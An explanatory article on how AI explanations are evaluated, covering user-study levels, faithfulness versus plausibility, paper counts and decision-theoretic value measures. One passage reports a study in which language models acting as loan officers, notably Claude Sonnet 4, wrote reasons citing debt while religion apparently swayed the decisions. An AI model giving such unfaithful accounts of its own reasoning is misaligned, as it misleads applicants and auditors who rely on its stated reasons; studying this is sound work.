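# Evaluating the quality of AI explanations with user studies

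## What is being evaluated, and the 2017 proposal to test it on people

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that builds and tests explanations of AI systems. An explanation here is information given to a person about why a model produced an output or how the model behaves in general. Most current models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a very large number of numerical parameters. Nobody can tell why a network produced an output by reading its parameters, but the bank, hospital or court that uses it may still have to give someone a reason.

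AI explanations are meant for people, so one way to evaluate them is to test them on people. In a user study, participants see a model's outputs and explanations, and researchers record how the participants rate the explanations, what they expect the model to do, or what they decide. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argued that the field should build its evaluation on such experiments. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) traces the current ways of classifying evaluations back to the scheme they proposed.

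### One rejected loan, explained five ways

Suppose a bank's model rejects Bob's loan application. His debts take up 45% of his income, and his credit accounts are on average 73 months old. Apart from the account ages, the figures are invented. XAI methods can produce at least five kinds of explanation for this decision.

| Kind of explanation | What Bob or the bank might see |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Debt-to-income ratio −0.42; age of accounts −0.15; income +0.10 |
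| Rules | Reject if debts exceed 40% of income and accounts average under 80 months |
| Similar examples | The files of three past applicants with figures close to Bob's, two of whom failed to repay |
| Counterfactual | With accounts averaging 80 months, the model would have approved the loan |
| Written reasons | "The applicant's debts are high for his income, and his credit history is short." |

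A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Here, a minus sign marks a contribution towards rejection. For an image or a text, the scores usually appear as a heatmap, with colours laid over the input. Rules may be the model itself, if the bank chose one simple enough to write down, or they may come from a surrogate, a simpler model that approximates the original.

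When an explanation consists of similar examples, the reader has to work out what they have in common, which suits some readers better than others. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) notes that a comparison with another person's credit score may help an engineer but is almost useless to the applicant.

A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. The account ages in the table come from a credit-approval demonstration in *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021), in which a rejected applicant was advised to raise their average account age from 73 to 80 months. Two other factors also had to improve, so a counterfactual that mentioned only account age would have been false. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022)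 sort explanations into 14 formats. They leave out counterfactuals because they argue that a counterfactual answers a different question and can take several formats.

Written reasons can come from a large language model that comments on its own decision, or from a system that has learned from notes by human loan officers. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes an IBM software toolkit that includes a method of the second kind. The paper also distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single output such as Bob's rejection, from global ones, which describe the whole model's behaviour. The rule in the table would be global if it held for every applicant.

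### Faithfulness, plausibility and understanding

Any of the five could be accurate, convincing or clear to Bob, and these are separate qualities. Faithfulness, also called correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that researchers often confuse the two or don't say which one they mean. A person understands the model if, after seeing the explanation, they have a correct picture of it that is good enough to predict what it would do with a different applicant.

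Loan decisions provide a real example of explanations that are plausible but not faithful. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers on synthetic applications and write out their reasoning, then compared pairs of applications that differed in one attribute. One pair differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, rejected one version and approved the other. Both explanations focused on the debt-to-income ratio, which was identical in the two applications. Claude described the ratio as an insurmountable problem when it rejected the first, but wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it when it approved the second.

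A human loan officer who read only one of the two responses would have found a sensible argument about debt. One such pair could be a fluke, since the researchers collected one response per version, but across 2,500 applications the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped between versions, only 12.4% of the model's responses gave religion as a reason.

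An accurate explanation can also seem implausible. In the same experiment, two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B, approved the more formally worded version of an application more often than the less formal one, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points. If such a model had rejected Bob for his tone, "You wrote too casually" would be an accurate explanation, but both Bob and the bank would find it absurd. Nauta and colleagues conclude more generally that if a model has learned nonsense from flawed data, a truthful explanation of it will look wrong, and a person looking at the explanation cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

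A faithful explanation also doesn't guarantee understanding. The bank could send Bob a complete and accurate list of the model's parameters and operations, and he would learn nothing from it. Conversely, a loan officer who has watched the model for two years may predict its rejections quite well, even if every written reason it produced was false.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They add that even an improvement in people's decisions proves nothing about faithfulness, and they illustrate this with an invented method that produces heatmaps over text. The heatmap highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will trust the model when the heatmap looks reasonable and doubt it otherwise, so they will make better decisions,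 even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its output. The example is deliberately extreme, but the point holds for any method whose explanations happen to look better when the model is right. A user study can measure plausibility, by asking people, and understanding, by testing them, but establishing faithfulness requires comparing the explanation with the model.

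### The complaint: "you'll know it when you see it"

Doshi-Velez and Kim used the term "interpretability", which they defined as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Research on the subject was growing rapidly, and they counted more than 20,000 publications from the previous five years. They also expected a European Union regulation to require explanations of certain automated decisions from 2018.

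Doshi-Velez and Kim saw researchers evaluating interpretability in two ways. Some used a system in an application, or a simplified version of one, and if it was useful, they inferred that it must be interpretable somehow. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as short lists of rules or linear models with few terms, and then built algorithms to find the best model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both approaches relied largely on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it".

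They saw some value in this habit, because the models that researchers called interpretable did look reasonable to people, who are the right judges. But it left basic questions unanswered. Is every model in an "interpretable" class equally interpretable, whether it is a list of 5 rules or 200? How should anyone compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples? Do a loan officer and an astronomer need the same kind of interpretability?

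### Why anyone needs an explanation

According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, some systems don't need explanations, such as programs that place advertisements, sort mail by postal code or prevent aircraft collisions. In these cases, either a bad output has no serious consequences, or engineers have studied and tested the problem so well that people trust the system despite its imperfections.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations become necessary when the formulation of the problem is incomplete, meaning that the people who built the system could not write down everything they wanted from it. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which can be quantified. Engineers can calculate how uncertain their estimate of a missile's location is and reason with the result. A bank with records of only 500 past loans can put an interval around its estimate of the default rate and narrow it by collecting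 more records. But if the bank wants its model to be fair and has no full definition of fairness, it cannot calculate an interval, and more records of the same kind will not help. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe this as the difference between quantified variance and unquantified bias.

They give five situations in which such gaps arise. In science, the goal is knowledge, and nobody can state completely what knowledge is. In safety, engineers cannot list every way a complex system might fail. In ethics, a notion like fairness in lending may be too abstract to encode, and a model may have a bias that nobody thought to guard against. An algorithm may optimise a stand-in for the real goal, as when a clinical system controls cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking the treatment. Finally, two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict, with the exact trade-off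 unknown. In each case, an explanation is one way to show the gap's effects so that a person can step in.

This is a good reason to want explanations, but it also makes wrong explanations more harmful. An explanation exposes a gap only if it is faithful to how the model reached its decision. An auditor who checked Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions by reading its written reasons would have wrongly concluded that religion did not affect the decisions.

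### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation for explanations. They based the scheme on a custom in the rest of machine learning, where applied work has to succeed in its application and general methods have to do well across many benchmarks.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users on the real task or a shortened version of it. For example, doctors might make diagnoses with the system's help, or students might use a homework-hint system and then take a test. For the bank, loan officers would work through actual files, and the researchers would count how many of the model's mistakes they caught. This is the most expensive level because it takes trained experts' time and needs careful experimental design. It also gives the strongest evidence, since it directly measures how well the system serves its purpose. But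 a result about loan officers is no guide to how an explanation would work for radiologists.

At this level, Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for a baseline of how much explanations written by people help other people do the same task. For example, an officer might review some files with the model's explanation and others with a note from an experienced colleague. Comparing the method only with no explanation would show whether it helps at all, but not how close it comes to the help people already give each other.

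Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, often lay people, but gives them a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Participants are cheaper and easier to find, so samples can be larger, and the researcher can hold other factors constant. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest it for general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best under severe time pressure. Its weakness is that the simplified task may not keep what matters in the real one. Someone recruited online to judge invented loans doesn't have to face customers or answer for bad debts, so whether the findings carry over to the bank has to be tested separately. Doshi-Velez and Kim also concede that an explanation's quality is hard to score without a stated goal.

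The 2017 proposal describes three experiments of this sort. In a binary forced choice, participants see two explanations, such as the feature attribution and the rule for Bob's rejection, and pick the better one. This quantifies the "you'll know it when you see it" standard and, by Jacovi and Goldberg's reasoning, measures plausibility.

In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. A prediction counts as correct if it matches that output, even when the model is wrong. A participant who correctly predicts that the model will reject Bob scores a point even if Bob would have repaid the loan. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard a 2009 test by Jonathan Chang and colleagues as a form of this experiment. Chang's team studied topic models, programs that sort the words of a document collection into themes, by asking people to tell a model's true output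 from a corrupted one.

In counterfactual simulation, participants see an input, an explanation and the model's output, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Given the rule from the table, a participant could answer that Bob needs older accounts or debts of no more than 40% of his income.

Both simulation experiments come closer to measuring understanding than the forced choice does, because a participant's answer can be wrong. A low score is still ambiguous, since participants may have failed to follow a faithful explanation or perfectly followed an unfaithful one.

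Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no participants. The researcher picks a formal measure as a proxy for explanation quality, such as the number of terms in a linear model or the depth of a decision tree, and shows that a new method scores better on it. This is cheap and quick. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the measure or the class of models. They also allow it when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. Without earlier validation, a better score shows only an improvement on the proxy.

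### A matrix of tasks and methods

The larger part of the plan was to connect the levels. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted results at one level to predict results at another, which would justify replacing an expensive experiment with a cheap one. To find those connections, they imagined a large matrix in which each row is a real task, each column is an explanation method, and each cell records how well people performed the task with the method. One cell might record how well doctors identified pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States when using a decision tree less than four levels deep.

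With enough cells filled, a standard technique called matrix factorisation could look for hidden structure. It assigns each task *i* a short list of numbers *u<sub>i</sub>* and each method *j* a list *v<sub>j</sub>* of the same length, chosen so that the known entries come out as nearly as possible as the products of the two lists:

*M<sub>ij</sub>* ≈ *u<sub>i</sub>* · *v<sub>j</sub>*

Recommendation systems use the same technique to predict how much a viewer will like a film from the ratings of other viewers. Here it would be used to predict how well an untested explanation method will work for a given task. Each position in the lists is a latent factor. A researcher might find that the first number is high for every task people do in a hurry and for every method with short explanations. This would give the researcher a hypothesis about what makes an explanation useful, based on data instead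 of intuition.

Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that this approach would be expensive. A table of twenty tasks and thirty methods has 600 cells, and filling each one properly takes an application-grounded experiment. They called for shared repositories of real problems linked to experts willing to evaluate the systems, including one of loan-discrimination cases in which the system has to assist a lawyer. Nine years later, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still list a standard benchmark for explanations among the field's open problems and say that earlier calls for reform have not led to cumulative progress.

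In the meantime, Doshi-Velez and Kim guessed what the factors might be, so that researchers could test the guesses in cheap human-grounded experiments. They proposed four factors for tasks: whether the user needs a global or a local explanation, which part of the problem is incomplete and how severely, how much time the user has, and how experienced the user is. Tasks from distant fields can be similar by these criteria. For example, preventing a medical error at the bedside and spotting abusive posts on social media both call for a quick decision about a single case.

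Their hypotheses about methods concern the basic units of an explanation, which they call cognitive chunks. The term comes from the psychology of memory, where a chunk is a group of items that a person handles as one. A chunk may be a raw feature, such as the age of Bob's oldest account, or something more meaningful to an expert, such as "thin credit history", which combines several features. The hypotheses cover what form the chunks take, how many there are, whether they build on one another, how they interact, and how well people cope with uncertainty in them. Counting chunks is difficult because they can hold different amounts of information. One typical past applicant is a single chunk but carries far more information than a single feature, so an explanation with five past applicants may not be comparable to one with five features.

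They also made a more modest recommendation than the matrix, that researchers should match the type of evaluation to the claim. Researchers who claim that their method helps loan officers should test it with loan officers, or at least with people doing a closely related task. Those who claim only a better algorithm for finding short rule lists can report the length and accuracy of the lists. The recommendation does not require a user study in every paper, which matters when interpreting any count of how many papers include one.

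### How often researchers test explanations on people

The most quoted count of explainable AI papers that include a study with people is also the lowest. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of academic literature. They found 18,254 papers with terms related to explainable AI in the title or abstract, of which 253 also contained terms that suggested human involvement. They read those 253 and set 16 aside as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 included some form of study with people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

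The figure surprised the team, which had expected 30 or 40%, Ashley Suh said in an interview with MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where she works. A gap that large is a reason to check the search, which could miss relevant papers. To pass the second filter, a title or abstract needed a word such as "human", "user" or "end-user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Neither "study" nor "participants" is on the list. An abstract that announces "a user study with 200 participants" would not pass unless another phrase matched, even though "user study" is the ordinary name for this kind of work. The filter also drops papers that mention their experiment only in the main text, and papers whose abstracts refer only to "radiologists" or "crowd workers". The team read none of the roughly 18,000 papers that failed the filter, and counted them all as having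 no human study when calculating the 0.7%.

Nauta and colleagues had found a very different share of papers with a user study, 22%. They read the main text of the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading conferences in AI and related fields between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked right. Of the papers with a user study, 23% had used domain experts, which comes to about 16 of the 312. The share with a user study stayed near 20% over the period, while quantitative evaluation in general became slightly more common.

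The two counts differ partly because Nauta and colleagues read every paper, while Suh and colleagues read only those that their search terms picked out. The denominators also differ. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers from selective conferences that introduce a method, which are the papers that most need a test. The 18,254 include any paper with "XAI" in its abstract, so if a hospital team applied an existing method to its own data without a user study, its paper counts as a failure to test on people. The published figures do not show how much of the thirtyfold gap comes from each difference.

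Other counts suggest that 128 is far too low. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 recent explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. About 11% of them, or some 65 papers, claimed a user study. Nauta and colleagues' 22% amounts to about 69 more, from earlier years. Together, these two samples contain more such papers than Suh and colleagues found in the whole literature of a decade. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of a single subfield, reviews 121 user studies from 100 articles.

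Suh and colleagues anticipated the objection and replied that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7%. The reply is fair, and it is defensible to make a similar claim, that between about a tenth and a fifth of papers on explanations at machine learning conferences report a test on people. The language model's answers agreed with human ones in 88% of cases, but the check covered only 25 cases, so the 11% is approximate too. There is no reliable number for papers outside the leading conferences. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, but their survey left out that field's conferences.

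Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues read closely, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many studies recruited college students to judge systems intended for doctors or pilots. Many evaluations consisted of asking participants whether they found the method explainable, yes or no, or whether they preferred it to an alternative with grammatical errors or faulty logic.

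## Deciding what the explanation is for

Many studies in Suh and colleagues' sample asked participants whether they found a method explainable, without specifying what the explanation should help them do. A study can instead name a task and measure whether people do it better with the explanation, but that measure is often missing. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people want explanations when they cannot write down everything they want from a system, and the same gap often leaves a study with no metric for whether the explanation worked. For example, a bank with a complete definition of fair lending could score its model against that definition and would not need an auditor to look for unfairness in the explanations. Without the definition, the bank cannot score the auditor's judgments either.

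Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanations. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust, and 18 to debug a model (they could name several goals). Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and only four had run a user study. Yet 26 said the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately, so at least seven people must have found explanations helpful without knowing how to check their quality. Research papers offer them little guidance. The same team surveyed conference papers and found that 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined any goal for explanations.

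### One refusal, several uses

Suppose the bank tells Bob that it rejected him because his debts take up 45% of his income. This is a good explanation if Bob wants to contest the refusal, because he can compare the figure with his own records. If the bank has counted a car loan he paid off last year, he can send proof.

The same sentence is a poor explanation for an engineer debugging the system. Someone may have typed Bob's debts in wrongly, or the software may count joint debts twice for every married applicant, and one sentence about one applicant cannot show which happened. The engineer needs to compare many files, which would not help Bob.

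Even Bob may want different things from an explanation at different times. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can describe the model perfectly and still be useless because it names something the applicant cannot change, such as age or race. That is true if Bob wants to know what to do before he reapplies. But if he wants to complain of discrimination, proof that the model would have approved the same application from someone of another race could be his best evidence.

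### Writing the use down as a decision problem

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025; revised 2026) proposes that anyone who presents a new explanation method should also state the decision it is meant to improve. The paper uses the standard form of a decision problem from statistics, which has a set of actions, a set of possible states of the world with a probability for each, and a utility function *u*(*a*, *s*) that gives the score for taking action *a* when the true state is *s*. The person doesn't know the state when they act, but they receive some information beforehand, called signals. In the usual case, the signals are the features of the input *X*, the model's prediction *Ŷ* and the explanation *Z*.

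Bob's and the engineer's uses then look quite different. The rows on reapplying and debugging follow the paper's examples.

| Use | Actions | Unknown state | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob contests the refusal | Appeal or accept | Whether the bank made an error | A reversed decision, minus the effort of appealing |
| Bob reapplies | Which details to change | How far the new output falls from approval | Higher the smaller the gap |
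| The engineer debugs | Which revised model to use | The correct outputs for new applications | The share the revised model gets right |

A simple utility function can ignore how hard advice is to follow, which matters to the person receiving it. For an applicant who is reapplying, Hullman and colleagues define utility as the negative square of the difference between the output the applicant wants and the one they get. Advice to double the applicant's income would therefore score as well as advice to close one credit card, provided both led to approval.

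As an example of the scoring, suppose that 40% of the patients referred to a clinic have a certain disease, and a doctor decides whether to biopsy each one. A biopsy that finds the disease has a utility of 1, a biopsy that finds nothing has a utility of 0, and not doing a biopsy has a utility of 0.5. A biopsy is therefore worthwhile when the patient's risk of having the disease is above 50%.

The rational baseline is the best average score for someone who knows the overall odds but nothing about the individual patient:

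*R*<sub>∅</sub> = max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

E is the average over patients. Performing a biopsy on everyone would score 0.40 and performing none would score 0.50, so the baseline is 0.50.

The rational benchmark is the best average score for someone who also sees a signal *V* and knows exactly how it relates to the disease:

*R<sub>V</sub>* = E<sub>*v*</sub>[max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *V* = *v*]]

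For each value *v* of the signal, this ideal reasoner works out the patient's risk and picks the better action. The benchmark is its average score. Suppose the features in a scan divide patients into two equal groups, with risks of 70% and 10%. The reasoner chooses a biopsy for the first group, scoring 0.70, and no biopsy for the second, scoring 0.50, so the benchmark is 0.60.

The explanation is a heatmap that sometimes highlights a suspicious area. It does so for 80% of the high-risk patients and 20% of the low-risk ones. The highlights don't match risk perfectly because the heatmap also responds to the brightness of the scan, which has nothing to do with the disease. The half of patients with a highlighted area have a 58% risk, compared with 22% for the other half.

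| What the ideal reasoner sees | Best policy | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the patient | No biopsies | 0.50 |
| The explanation | Biopsy the half with a 58% risk | 0.54 |
| The features | Biopsy the half with a 70% risk | 0.60 |
| The features and the explanation | Biopsy the half with a 70% risk | 0.60 |

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from the explanation

The last two rows of the table are equal, and Hullman and colleagues prove that this always happens. If a method computes its explanation from the features and the prediction, an ideal reasoner who already has both gains nothing from it:

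*R*<sub>*X*∪*Ŷ*∪*Z*</sub> = *R*<sub>*X*∪*Ŷ*</sub>

The proof relies on a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1953. If someone who has signal A can produce signal B from it without learning anything more about the state, then A is at least as useful as B in every decision problem. Someone with the features and the prediction can compute the explanation, so those two signals are at least as useful as all three together. Someone with all three can ignore the explanation, so the three are also at least as useful as the two, and the scores must be equal. By the same reasoning, the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has the features.

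No doctor reasons perfectly, and when an explanation of this kind improves a doctor's decisions, it does so by making up for one of the doctor's limitations. Hullman and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. First, a doctor may misread the scan and find the heatmap easier to interpret. Second, a doctor may know the odds but choose inconsistently, for example when short of time. Comparing the highlighted area with their own medical knowledge could help this second doctor judge whether the prediction is right.

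By this reasoning, someone who knows nothing about the disease or the model's record cannot benefit from the heatmap, because they have no reason to think it highlights the right place. They need direct information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the paper, Jessica Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such probabilities as part of explainable AI.

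The proof assumes that the explanation is a fixed function of the input and the prediction. This is reasonable when the unknown state is a fact about the patient, but it limits how well the proof applies to audits, where the unknown is the model itself. Two loan models can both reject Bob, one because of his debts and the other because of his religion. An explanation that draws on a model's internal workings may differ between the two even though the input and output are identical, so it can be informative even to an ideal reasoner.

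### How much an explanation could help, and how much it does

Hullman and colleagues define three values of an explanation, two of which researchers can calculate before they test the explanation on anyone.

The theoretic value is *R<sub>X</sub>* − *R*<sub>∅</sub>, the most that anyone could gain from information about individual cases. In the clinic, it is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. The calculation uses the features instead of the explanation because the heatmap may help a doctor find information in the scan that the heatmap doesn't contain. If the theoretic value is close to zero, a user study on that task is a waste of money. This maximum only holds if the doctors have no other information, so a doctor who has examined the patient in person may exceed it.

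The human-complementary value leaves out what people already know. It is *R*<sub>*H*∪*X*</sub> − *R<sub>H</sub>*, where *H* stands for people's own judgements without the model. Suppose the clinic's doctors, working from the scan alone, perform biopsies on half their patients and find the disease in 54% of those. They score 0.52. An ideal reasoner who saw only the doctors' decisions could do no better than follow them, and would also score 0.52. If the reasoner saw the features as well, it would score 0.60, so the human-complementary value is 0.08.

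The two values differ more in the paper's original version, where an ideal reasoner estimates house prices from the year of construction, the number of bedrooms and the building material. These features reduce the average error by 24.2 percentage points compared with knowing only the general distribution of prices. The reduction is only 9 points if the reasoner already has human estimates, because those contain much of the same information. Similarly, a heatmap that correctly highlights a breast lesion adds little if the radiologist has already found the lesion, an example that Moshkovitz and colleagues mention.

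Only the behavioural value requires an experiment with the explanation. It is the average score of people who have the explanation minus the average score of people who have everything except the explanation. If doctors with the scan and the prediction score 0.52, and those who also get the heatmap score 0.55, the behavioural value is 0.03. This gain is not negligible when the theoretic value is 0.10 and doctors who start at 0.52 can gain at most 0.08. Their 0.55 is also above 0.54, the best possible score from the heatmap alone, so they must have used other information too.

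Unlike the other two values, the behavioural value can be negative, because an explanation can make decisions worse. It can also exceed the theoretic value. For example, doctors who performed a biopsy on every patient would score 0.40, and an explanation that raised their score to 0.60 would have a behavioural value of 0.20.

None of the three values measures faithfulness directly. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical heatmap, which highlights random punctuation when the model is wrong, could have a high behavioural value. Hullman and colleagues accept this, saying that faithfulness is not guaranteed to be necessary or sufficient for an explanation to help people. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary in most cases, but allow an exception when someone wants to know only whether to rely on a particular output. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the framework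 penalises unfaithful explanations in tasks where the answer is a fact about the model. For example, if auditors have to find out whether a loan model uses religion, an explanation that hides this will lower their scores. In other tasks, the framework may reward unfaithful explanations.

### Two old experiments and a simulated audit

The 2026 revision applies the framework to two earlier experiments. In a 2019 study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, participants judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive. One heatmap highlighted the ten words with the largest weights in the model, and another highlighted ten random words. Hullman and colleagues put the value of the real heatmap at 0.10 and that of the random one at 0.07. These values can be read as differences in accuracy because a correct judgement scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

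A researcher who compared the real heatmap only with no heatmap would therefore have reported a gain of 10 percentage points, though seven of those points came from highlighting that contained no information about the model. One possible reason is that any highlighting makes people more willing to follow the prediction, which helps if the model is better at the task than they are. If so, people would follow the model just as readily when it was wrong. The framework doesn't rule out the random heatmap as an explanation, because it did help participants. Only the comparison between the two heatmaps shows how little it mattered which words were highlighted.

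The other reanalysis uses a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people decided whether reviews were positive or negative. They saw a language model's prediction, along with words highlighted by either an expert or one of three automatic methods. Hullman and colleagues list the experiment among several that found no evidence that explanations improve decisions beyond what the prediction alone achieves. They suggest that such results may partly reflect tasks in which neither people nor the model could add much to the other's judgment. If so, the results are weak evidence of how the same explanations would affect decisions in other tasks.

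Estimating the ceilings is difficult with text or images. Since every review is different, an ideal reasoner who had seen the data would know the answer for each one and score perfectly. Hullman and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar reviews and treating each group as a single signal. They warn that the ceiling is then guaranteed to hold only if participants see the grouped signals too. Participants in the two earlier experiments had read actual reviews, so they could in principle have exceeded the estimated ceilings. For the 2019 study, the team also had to recreate the explanations, because the dataset did not include the ones participants had seen.

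The revision's audit example concerns facts about a model. The researchers trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. The auditor sees a prompt and the text one of the models generated, and has to decide whether that model is toxic. The explanation comes from a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 units, which breaks down a network's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to a particular kind of text. Alibaba's language model Qwen3-14B wrote a short description of each feature.

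The researchers had chosen the training data, so they knew the right answer in every case. This is a useful way around the missing metric. Nobody has fully defined everything that could be wrong with a model, but researchers can plant a specific fault and measure whether an explanation helps auditors find it. An explanation that helps auditors find planted faults may not help them find faults that nobody thought to plant.

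No person took part in the audit. Qwen3-14B wrote the descriptions and also played the auditor, with and without them, so the result concerns how well a language model uses its own notes. As printed in the paper's appendix, only the prompt with the descriptions begins by casting Qwen3-14B as a "model security analyst", and that instruction could account for some of any difference between the two conditions.

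### When nobody can supply the state or the utility

The framework needs a true state to score decisions against, which can be hard to find even in medicine. For a demonstration with chest X-rays, Hullman and colleagues defined heart disease by age-adjusted limits on two blood tests. They had no record of decisions about biopsies, so they used a set of rules to infer those decisions from radiologists' reports. Both substitutions are reasonable, but each is another way the score can fail to reflect what doctors care about.

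The utility function is a bigger problem because it is a value judgement. In the invented clinic, a value of 0.5 for no biopsy implies that a missed disease is as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For an aggressive cancer, the clinic might prefer a value of 0.2, which makes a biopsy worthwhile at any risk above 20%. With the same patients and heatmap, the baseline then becomes 0.40, from performing a biopsy on everyone, and the benchmark with the features becomes 0.45, so the theoretic value halves to 0.05. The explanation alone is now worth nothing to an ideal reasoner, because both of its groups, at 58% and 22%, are above the threshold.

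Hullman and colleagues reply that evaluators can test a whole class of decision problems at once. They use proper scoring rules, which give people the best average score for stating the probability they really believe. When the state has two possible values, such as ill or healthy, evaluators can rewrite any decision problem in terms of simple scoring rules, each with a single threshold. If one signal is at least as valuable as another at every threshold, it is the better choice whatever the clinic's values are.

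This works well for comparing signals, but less well for deciding whether an explanation is worth testing. For that, the paper takes the lowest theoretic value across all thresholds from 0 to 1. The lowest value is always zero, because at a threshold of 0 the doctor biopsies everyone, whatever the scan shows. In the clinic, the features have no value at any threshold below 10% or above 70%. Someone still has to decide which thresholds are reasonable, but that is easier than agreeing on a single number, and a group of doctors could probably do it.

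Varying the threshold doesn't help if the decision problem leaves out a relevant consideration. An evaluation that scores loan officers only on how many borrowers repay cannot reveal unfairness to a religious minority, whatever weights it gives to bad loans and lost customers. Hullman and colleagues concede that decision theory is poorly suited to some choices, such as investing in unusual start-ups, for which past data may be no guide, and they leave these cases to future work.

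Incompleteness justifies vague goals in fewer papers than one might expect. Jessica Hullman wrote, in reply to a comment on her post, that she would welcome vague papers if they were exploring problems that are hard to specify, but that researchers struggle to state clear goals even for problems that aren't. Tasks such as reading a biopsy, spotting a fake review or finding a planted fault have answers that an experimenter can check. Moshkovitz and colleagues want each evaluation to name its task, users, criteria for success and relevant trade-offs, rather than a single benchmark for every explanation. Like Doshi-Velez and Kim, they accept an automatic measure once experiments with people have validated it, but only for the task on which it was validated.

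Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that deep learning could make progress long before anyone had a theory of it because researchers could measure which methods made better predictions. Explanation research has no comparable measure, and they expect that more methods without one will add to the confusion.

### Explanations as answers to a particular person

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) propose a similar measure in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, drawing on philosophy and cognitive science. They treat an explanation as a speaker's answer to a listener's "why?" and require it to name an actual cause. They measure how good it is by how much hearing it increases the listener's expected reward.

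In one example, a house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought. A neighbour who also has a thatched roof asks why, because he is deciding whether to replace it. He considers four possibilities equally likely: thatch alone causes such fires, drought alone does, both are needed, or either is enough. In fact, both are needed. Replacing the roof has a reward of 0. Keeping it has a reward of −1 if thatch can cause fires and +1 if it cannot.

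The speaker can truthfully blame the thatch or the drought, and each answer rules out one of the four possibilities. The neighbour's expected reward for keeping the roof is −0.5 before he hears either answer. If he takes the answer literally, his expected reward falls to −1 with the thatch answer and rises to about −0.33 with the drought answer. Replacing the roof is the better choice in every case, so a perfect reasoner would do it without any explanation. But a neighbour who makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value will choose better after hearing the thatch answer. The drought answer, though true, would make him more likely to choose wrongly than hearing nothing.

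Harding and colleagues apply the same idea to an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in which four people explain a road death. A physician cites multiple haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake and a town planner the tall shrubs at the corner. All four describe parts of the same chain of causes. The best part to mention depends on the decision the audience has to make, not on the speaker's profession. If the physician had seen the crash and a court asked whether the driver was distracted, a description of the injuries would be a bad answer.

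When the speaker doesn't know what the listener has to decide, Harding and colleagues use a "manipulation game" in place of the real decision. The listener picks one factor to change and scores a point if the change would alter the outcome, and the score is averaged over different circumstances. Suppose fires need both thatch and drought, and 80% of summers are dry but only 30% of houses are thatched. Changing the roof would alter the outcome in the 80% of cases with a drought, while changing the weather would alter it in only the 30% with thatch, so the speaker should mention the thatch.

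Researchers who evaluate AI explanations could use the game as a general-purpose score when they cannot specify the user's goal. It resembles Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual simulation, in which participants say what change would alter a model's output. But using it assumes that users want to control the outcome. An auditor, for example, may know how to turn any rejection into an approval but still needs a standard of fairness to judge the model by.

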